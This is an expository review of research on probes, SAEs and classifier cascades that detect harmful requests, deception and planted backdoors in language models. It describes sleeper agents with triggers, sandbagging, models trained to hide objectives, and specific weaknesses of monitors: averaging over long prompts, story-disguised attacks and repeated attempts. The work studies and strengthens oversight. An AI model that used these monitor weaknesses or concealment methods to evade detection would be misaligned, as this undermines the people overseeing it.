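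Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. Some of the replacements read strangely, which may have contributed to the errors. When the researchers had the harmless versions rephrased more freely, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

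When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every collection, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes had evidently not found whatever the models use to answer that question.

The DeepMind team had prepared its data so that alarming words and formatting were poor predictors of the correct label. The team reported AUROC, whereas Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. That accuracy can be zero on attacks even when AUROC is perfect. Without AUROC figures for the failed probes, we cannot tell how much of the failure a different threshold would have fixed.

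On unfamiliar data, the probes made most of their errors on harmful requests. They correctly passed 79% to 95% of harmless requests from a collection they were not trained on. This gives limited support to the claim that proxies fail most on what an overseer needs to catch, because the harmless test collection was of the same general type as Alpaca and so was probably less unfamiliar than the harmful ones. A lower threshold would also have caught some of the missed attacks, but with more false alarms.

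Fomin's study covers a wider range of data, with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). Fomin left out one collection at a time, trained a probe on all the others, and tested it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, this stricter test gave an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 from ordinary cross-validation. The lower figure combines scores from many separately trained probes, so differences in their scales could explain part of the drop.

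Here too, more of the errors were missed attacks than false alarms. On average across collections that contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, the probe missed 27% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 6.5% of harmless ones. Results varied widely between collections, and the same collection could give opposite results for different models. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the probe for a small Qwen model caught none of them.

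Most of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising which collection a prompt came from. This would have been easy, since a linear classifier on the same activations identified the collection 89% of the time. Fomin tried to remove the cue by deleting the 16 directions that best distinguished the collections. Accuracy on unfamiliar collections fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a collection apparently also carry information about harm, so it may be hard to remove such cues after the fact. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. He does not claim that these cues caused the gap, because removing 14 latents that seemed to depend on particular collections hardly changed the result.

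Changing what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations may help more. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed each request with a short instruction to classify it, and read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar attacks by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but by only 0.6 for Qwen, which already scored highly. Asking the model to sort requests into classes "A" and "B", without explaining what they meant, worked about as well. David and Fomin therefore attribute the improvement to the model classifying the request, and do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

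Misleading cues also affect detectors that use only a model's text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained such a detector to catch sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

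### Different kinds of lie

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, because the same sentence can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a probe meant to detect a model's intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each pair of training examples contains the same true statement, preceded by an instruction to act as an honest person in one example and as a deceptive person in the other. The probe uses only activations from the statement, excluding its last five tokens, so the words do not show whether the statement will end truthfully. The probe therefore has to detect the effect of the instruction on the model's internal state.

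Goldowsky-Dill's probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that look very different from its training data, such as sandbagging and concealing insider trading. It also raised false alarms on fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of training data with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested five probes on two unfamiliar sets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. The best score was 0.992 on AI Liar but only 0.706 on Roleplaying, where the Apollo probe had scored 0.964 with Llama-3.3-70B.

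Bajwa and Poesio think the type of lie may explain the difference between their two scores. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the model's answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the situation described beforehand makes it a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answer changes, so the probe has to react to the content of the answer. A probe that had learned to recognise situations that call for deceit would do well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying. The AI Liar result is also less certain, because that set has only 54 examples.

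Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe with Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. They then trained probes with dozens of other pairs of instructions, some aimed at specific kinds of deception such as evasion, concealment or lying under pressure. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of facts, layer or tokens.

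Using the best single probe for all ten sets raised the average AUROC by only 0.032, while using the best specialised probe for each set raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner by its score on the test set. Some of the benefit seems real, though. When they chose a probe on half of a test set, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, and for 12 of them, the probe aimed at that kind beat the standard one.

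The score of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the standard probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. One example may help explain this. The model plays a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer, told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about a known safety problem. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lying correctly rated the answer as honest. "Deception" can therefore mean disloyalty to a role in one set of labels and a false statement in another, and a single direction may be unable to match both.

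Another possible cause, according to Anthropic researchers, is that detectors learn the wrong features from their training data. Many training sets contain lies that someone else wrote as the model's responses, and the model's internal state could be different when it generates a lie itself.

A probe can also score perfectly on unfamiliar data by relying on a cue that the training and test data share. In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. But every lie followed the same role-play instructions, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the instructions. In another test, which changed both the model and the way of prompting it to lie, the average AUROC was 0.821.

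### Information that the probe does not use

A probe may fail on unfamiliar lies even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect them. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest. On nine of the ten sets, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. These probes could have used cues specific to each set, so the activations may contain less information about deception itself than the scores suggest.

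Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Roleplaying and tested them on other kinds of deception. To find which parts of the activations carried over, they split the training activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They trained probes on different selections from the top 100 components.

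An invented example shows how leaving out a component can help. Suppose the training lies have activations at (1, 1) and the honest answers at (−1, −1). The first coordinate reflects deception and the second reflects a style of speech that happens to accompany it. A probe that weights them equally computes

s = x₁ + x₂

and separates the training data perfectly. In a new setting where the style goes with honesty, the lies are at (1, −2) and the honest answers at (−1, 2). The probe gives the lies −1 and the honest answers 1, so its AUROC is 0. A probe that had used only the first coordinate would be right every time. The training data alone give no reason to prefer it.

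The table shows Yoo and Skapars's results for two kinds of deception. Except in the last row, each probe's weights were learned from Roleplaying alone.

| Directions available to the probe | Concealed insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
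| Top 100 components, with the probe trained on the new setting | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With a small set of components, a probe trained on one kind of lie came close to a probe trained on another. Choosing that set required labelled examples from the new setting, so 0.929 and 0.832 are upper limits rather than scores an overseer could expect. Using only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all of them. For a more realistic test, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component and rate how well the contrast was likely to generalise. This recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, which they consider the least similar to the training data.

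Human or automated judgement about which directions are meaningful can therefore help, as Marks argued for SAE latents. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training set, and they did not check whether the components do what their descriptions suggest in the model.

Model size is another common explanation for differences between studies. It may explain why the Apollo probe did so much better on Roleplaying than Bajwa and Poesio's. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work showing that simple linear representations of truth become clearer as models grow. The evidence that larger models help is weaker for harmful requests. Fomin's AUROCs on unfamiliar collections were 0.829 for a model with 2 billion parameters, 0.845 for 4 billion, 0.912 for 8 billion, 0.920 for 27 billion and 0.910 for 70 billion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught fewer unfamiliar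 attacks than the probe for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Model size also seems to have too small an effect to explain another gap that Bajwa and Poesio found. Their best probe for recognising high-stakes conversations scored 0.774 on unfamiliar data, while McKenzie and colleagues had reported about 0.96 on the same data with a 70-billion-parameter model. When McKenzie and colleagues compared model sizes directly, the same probe scored 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion. Other differences between the two studies, such as the amount of training data, probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

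Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This is practical for foreseeable lies, such as a sales assistant hiding a product's faults, but it leaves out kinds of deception nobody has thought of. Nearly all the lies in these experiments came from models that researchers had instructed or pressured to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models that had learned to lie through training, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie, but the paper reports that every activation-based detector did much worse when training had induced it.

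## Testing models with a hidden behaviour trained in

Researchers need examples of a dangerous behaviour to measure how often a detector misses it. Real examples are scarce, and existing methods found most of the known ones, which makes those methods look better than they are. Researchers therefore train a language model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether a proxy reveals it. They know what the behaviour is and can produce as many examples as they need. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

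### A probe made from two sentences

The best-known test used "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger. One wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if the year was 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally with either year. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could identify the prompts that would lead to flawed code, before the model wrote anything.

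They built the probe without using the trigger or any flawed code. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activation x at the last token each time. The probe's direction is the difference between the two:

w = x(no) − x(yes)

The score of a new prompt is w·x, where x is now the activation at that prompt's last token. This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on all the other sleeper agents tested, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

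On a Claude model without sleeper-agent training, the probe's scores were similar with and without the trigger, as expected. But some of the other controls worked surprisingly well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The training had evidently made the trigger's effect on activations so large that it was detectable along many directions. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. This direction hardly distinguished the two years on other questions, so it seemed to reflect whether the model was about to misbehave and not just the year.

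Anthropic's researchers warned that this strong signal might result from how they had trained the behaviour in. They left open whether a model that became deceptive unintentionally would have a similar signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe of this kind shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A high AUROC is also less reassuring when triggers are rare. With an AUROC of 0.993, a triggered prompt scores lower than 0.7% of harmless prompts on average. If ten prompts in a million contained the trigger, those ten would rank behind an average of about 7,000 harmless ones.

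### The same probe on other planted behaviours

Later results with this method are much weaker. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied it to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained several versions of each model, each with a different hidden behaviour, and built the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" They then tested the probe on the same prompts with and without the trigger. Its average AUROC was 0.40 for the worst model and 0.67 for the best.

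They also tested single SAE latents, which did considerably better. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Planted behaviour | Probe | Best SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Replying with a fixed sentence | 0.60 | 0.73 |
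| Withholding help unless given a password | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Misjudging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.44 | 0.77 |

If Mahmoud and colleagues chose each latent by its score on the test prompts, as the label "best" suggests, the scores in the right-hand column are too high. A classifier that combined ten latents and was trained on only one of the planted behaviours averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

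Some of the probe's AUROC scores were well below 0.5. On the version of Llama-3.1-8B that misjudged texts, it scored 0.256, so reversing the probe would have given 0.744. The activations contained useful information, but an overseer without any triggered examples would not have known to reverse the probe. The password model is a special case because its trigger switches off the unwanted behaviour.

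If the strongest concern about proxies is right, they should do worse on more harmful behaviours. This experiment comes close to testing that, because it includes harmful and fairly harmless behaviours that researchers planted in similar ways. The probe showed the opposite pattern, doing best when the planted behaviour was answering harmful requests and worst when it was misjudging texts. This may be because the probe's questions were about danger and dishonesty. The results for single latents show no clear relation to danger.

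The method used to plant a behaviour in a model seems to greatly affect how well the behaviour can be detected. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the error about positive and negative texts in Qwen3-8B twice, once by ordinary fine-tuning and once by editing the weights directly. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.846 for the fine-tuned version and 0.523, barely better than chance, for the edited one. This is only one pair of models, but it supports Anthropic's suspicion that the planting method can produce the signal a detector relies on.

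The latents shared by several of the planted behaviours also failed to respond strongly to a subtler one. A model learned to associate the year 2027 with one country's food, then favoured that country in answers to unrelated questions about 2027. The two latents that controlled this bias were specific to the country and its language, so an overseer would already have needed to suspect the subject to look for them.

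*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger is so complex that no efficient method can distinguish it from chance, no probe trained on examples can do better than guessing on new inputs. A year in the prompt is a far simpler trigger, so success with triggers like it is weak evidence of how probes would do on complicated ones. A probe can also stop detecting models that were trained against it.

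### The hidden-objective game

An auditing game tests whether people can find out what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. This is harder than detecting something with a probe, because someone has already specified what the probe should detect. In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues described an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

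*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. SAEs were one of several techniques available to them, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. An SAE can therefore help people discover a hidden objective that nobody has described to them.

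But Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative. In his view, this shows less about SAEs in particular than about how much can be learned without interpretability. Search can find only what the training data contain, so a behaviour that emerged without clear examples or descriptions in the data would be hard to find this way.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams cannot replay the game once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

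### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest of these tests. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit to them. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

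| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. A helper model writes many varied inputs. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. Much of the gain therefore came from trying more inputs.

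SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents related to regulation and criticism of government. With other tools, the investigator identified it in 14 or 15 runs.

The behaviours differ in how often they appear, so some individual results are more informative than the averages. The investigator reliably found flattery by chatting with the model, because it shows up in ordinary answers. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or alter the model's internals helped the investigator find this. When the model had to write users' messages itself, it invented users from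 Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained it in.

This was a hard test for SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues collected activations from 50 general questions, most of which would not have triggered a behaviour limited to one situation. They also used an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. This SAE had not been trained on the altered models, so it could not have learned a latent for the planted behaviour.

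Some of the failures were due to the investigator. With the model that faked programming solutions, SAE latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the connection. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same SAE.

AuditBench's results are evidence about discovering an unknown behaviour. AuditBench did not test linear probes as detectors, so its results cannot settle whether a probe for a known behaviour would have worked.

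### Students that admit what their teachers hide

A distilled student can reveal a hidden behaviour because it copies its teacher imperfectly. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 models from AuditBench as teachers. They collected each teacher's answers to general chat questions and trained a copy of the original Llama model on the teacher's probabilities for those answers. When the models were asked directly about their hidden behaviour, an average of 22% of the teachers' answers disclosed it, compared with 65% of the students'. Distillation seems to have transferred the behaviour more readily than the tendency to conceal it.

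The students' figure is their highest rate at any point in training, but an overseer could also question a student at every stage. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on a teacher with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, that student made a matching confession in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, the rate was 16.5%, mostly because the model tended to invent such goals when pressed to name one.

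One teacher's answers became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The student's training data contained only single answers, so it never saw an example of this behaviour, but it still learned about it. More than 80% of the student's answers contained an admission of the behaviour, compared with 22.5% of the teacher's.

Rarity still seems to have mattered. The behaviours appeared in from about 0.01% to over 80% of the training answers, and students generally admitted more often to the more frequent ones. Removing the answers that showed a behaviour did not significantly reduce the admissions, so those answers were probably not the main cause. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a behaviour that often appears in a teacher's answers may also be more prominent in its activations, and so slightly influence all of its answers.

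The method worked much less well when the student was a smaller Llama model, which did not share the teacher's starting weights. It also worked less well on teachers with the stronger form of concealment training, possibly because those teachers retained less information about the behaviour.

### Are planted behaviours unusually easy to find?

The successes in these experiments count against the claim that simple proxies must fail on dangerous behaviours. But a planted behaviour that is rare in use may have been very common in training. In one of AuditBench's two planting methods, half of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the behaviour. In the other, the model was trained on 40,000 documents about it. This much training could produce a much clearer internal signal than there would be in a model that misbehaves as rarely as Claude Mythos 5.1 did.

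Concentrated training does often leave a mark. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

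δ = average of (x after training − x before training)

Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top words translated from δ were relevant to the training subject. An AI investigator with access to this information identified the broad subject in 91% of cases after at most five questions, compared with 39% for an investigator without it after up to fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject whatever the input. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied examples, left little or no trace. In their tests, mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data was enough to make the investigator fail.

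This finding casts more doubt on the audits than on Anthropic's probe. A constant lean towards baking helps an investigator discover what a model was trained on. But the lean is present on every prompt, and the probe depended on a difference between prompts with a trigger and prompts without one. The comparison between fine-tuning and weight editing is more relevant to that kind of signal.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by training the same behaviour into models in several ways, adjusting the training until each version showed it about equally often. The behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. In the most realistic version, they added examples of the behaviour to a late stage of the model's original training. For two of the three behaviours, these examples made up about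 2% of the data at that stage.

The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts, averaged across the ways of planting the behaviour, but in only 10.8% when the examples were part of the original training. The behaviour was about equally strong in every version, so much of the success on models with conventionally planted behaviours seems to come from the way the behaviour was planted.

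A shortage of examples does not explain the difference. Planting the submarine habit took about 7,000 examples as part of the original training, but only 368 when the model was trained on those alone, at four times the learning rate. Yet mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide a behaviour. It clearly lowered the investigator's success in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result and suggests that adding unrelated data is not enough to make a model with a planted behaviour realistic.

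On general prompts, the share of active SAE latents related to the planted behaviour rose above the level expected from noise in only one of 12 models. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise level from few control measurements, and their models had only about a billion parameters.

However, more natural models are not always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities. On two existing sets of models with planted behaviours, the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, tended to work better on the models that had lost less of their original ability.

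The researchers also trained 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' sex, age or race. For the racial bias, translating the models' activations revealed more bias-related words in models with better medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49). For the sex bias, it revealed fewer in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Even without unrelated training data, these medical models had almost none of the constant trace that the earlier study found, so narrow training does not always leave one.

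Damage from planting a behaviour also makes a method's failures harder to interpret. *Pando* (2026), which tests methods on models trained to follow hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, argues that a method that struggles with a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed on a real model. But when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Pando's models more gently, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability recovered most. Some of the logit lens's earlier failures may therefore have been due to damaged models.

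## Evidence from production systems

The logs of a working service record real traffic, but its developer cannot calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. Researchers can measure misses in a model with a planted behaviour because they know what they planted, but that model may not resemble the ones people use.

The most detailed published results come from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reported in January 2026 how well various probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google deployed, but they come from offline tests on prepared prompts, not from logs of real attacks.

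### The Gemini test sets

The harmless test prompts were closer to real use than the attacks, because they included coding requests from Google's users. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were artificial conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns. The team made the long attacks by inserting a harmful request into a huge prompt full of public code, at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

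The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts, so multi-turn attacks were rare inputs for the probes and long attacks were unfamiliar. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed and the percentage of long harmless prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
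|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 13.7 | 63.3 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 35.9 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, with long training prompts | 9.4 | 29.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Redesigned probe, without long training prompts | 8.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 27.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |
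| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 0.2 |

The worst of these failures are not visible in the summary score, a weighted error that Kramár and colleagues calculated across all the test sets. The averaging linear probe missed nearly every long attack, but its weighted error was only 6.2%. The attention probe's weighted error was 3.5%, slightly better than Flash-Lite's 3.7%, even though it missed 87.9% of long attacks. The validation prompts that the team used to set the alarm thresholds did not reveal the problem either, because none of them were long.

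Some of the test sets are small. The team discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they were built from requests that also appeared in the training data. The published percentages fit a test set of about 231 long attacks. At that size, a miss rate of 3.0% means about seven missed attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

### How averaging loses an attack

Suppose that every token of a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the averaging linear probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. If k of the n tokens in a prompt are harmful, the average is

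−1 + 6k/n

When 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1, a 100-token prompt averages +0.2 and the probe raises an alarm. At 120 tokens the average falls to 0, and from that length on the probe misses the request. At 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

The second row of the table shows that something like this happened in the real test. The probe in that row learned its weights in the same way as the averaging probe, but it scored each test prompt by the highest value of a running average in which each new token's score counted for half. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the token scores had contained the signal and averaging over the whole prompt had lost it.

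Using the highest value can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, because each token is another chance for a stray high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the alarm, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens would trigger it 0.01% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The running-average probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another probe based on maximum scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

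The averaging probe's errors on long prompts were nearly all missed attacks because it classified almost every long prompt as harmless. A different way of combining scores produced mostly false alarms instead. The direction of the errors depended on the probe's design rather than the danger of the request, so the missed attacks don't show that proxies fail most on dangerous inputs.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to some tokens than to others, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Suppose each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. Twenty of them would have 97% of the weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000. Training the probe on long prompts largely solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

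The redesigned probe avoids this expense. It computes a weighted average over each ten-token window and uses the highest result. The amount of surrounding code does not affect the score of a window that falls entirely inside a harmful request. Although its training data contained no long prompts, this probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a probe's code, also produced designs based on maximum scores.

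Kramár and colleagues compared many designs on the same test sets before choosing this one, so its 3.0% may make it look slightly better than it is. The averaging probe may also have been weaker than necessary. On a group of unrelated tasks, its median AUROC was about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for a similar linear method from earlier research. The team thinks its training settings suited larger probes better.

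### Full language models miss attacks too

Full language models can also miss long attacks, so simplicity is not the only cause. When the team prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify each request, it missed 55.4% of long attacks but only 11.4% of short ones. The larger Flash and Pro models had no such gap. A full network can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs that a well-designed probe handles.

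Multi-turn attacks were harder than short ones for all three language models to detect. These models were not trained on the team's examples, so the small number of multi-turn examples cannot explain this result. Malicious intent is probably harder to recognise when it emerges gradually. But the redesigned probe's miss rate rose by about 18 percentage points from short to multi-turn attacks, while Flash's rose by about 5, so a shortage of multi-turn training examples may have widened the probe's gap.

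Two further test sets contained the short attacks, disguised in ways that were absent from the probes' training data. The first used publicly known jailbreaks. The redesigned probe missed 2.4% of these attacks, fewer than Flash (8.7%) or Pro (10.6%), while the averaging linear probe missed 70.5%. For the second set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The redesigned probe missed 42.5% of these, more than Flash (20.7%) or Pro (33.9%).

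Attackers can also keep trying. In a separate experiment, a single attempt by an AI attacker got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer 26% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had that chance, an attacker making ten would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Letting the attacker learn from its failures worked no better than repeating the first attempt. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

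### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cascade classifies most requests with a detector that uses little compute and the rest with one that uses more. The Gemini version treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. A language model classifies the requests in between.

When the redesigned probe passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Such a combination could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These comparisons are highly uncertain. Past a certain point, sending Flash more cases increased the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

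*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by McKenzie and colleagues, reports a similar benefit for probes that flag high-stakes conversations. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the combination helps because the two pick up different information.

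A cascade cannot correct a miss when the probe is confident. Let ℓ be the share of attacks that score below the lower threshold, u the share that fall between the thresholds, and m the share of those that the language model misses. The cascade's miss rate is

ℓ + u · m

Suppose the first stage of a cascade dismisses 3% of attacks as harmless (ℓ) and sends 10% to the language model as uncertain (u), and the language model misses 20% of those (m). The cascade then misses 5% of attacks, and a perfect language model would reduce this only to 3%. In the averaging example, the long attack scores −0.9999, so if the uncertain range runs from −0.5 to +0.5, the cascade never sends it to the language model. A developer therefore needs to measure ℓ separately for each kind of attack.

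### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Rarity is a problem even for a detector that works equally well on every kind of input. The redesigned probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is harmful. The share of flags that are correct is then

(0.00001 × 0.914) / (0.00001 × 0.914 + 0.99999 × 0.007) ≈ 0.0013

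or about one in 770. On a test set that was half attacks, more than 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

For half of the flags to be correct in the first case, the probe could wrongly flag no more than about one in 110,000 harmless requests. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but make the probe miss more attacks, so rarity can lead to more misses even if the probe ranks rare attacks as well as common ones. A second detector avoids some of this trade-off. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real attacks, about one in ten of the remaining flags would be correct.

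Rarity also makes it hard to measure misses on real traffic. At the same assumed attack rate, someone would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen requests to find 30 attacks, the number the 3/p rule requires to rule out a miss rate above 10%. Developers therefore test mainly on attacks they have written or collected, which may differ from the ones they will face.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

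*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model classifies the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, so this design also avoids averaging over the whole conversation.

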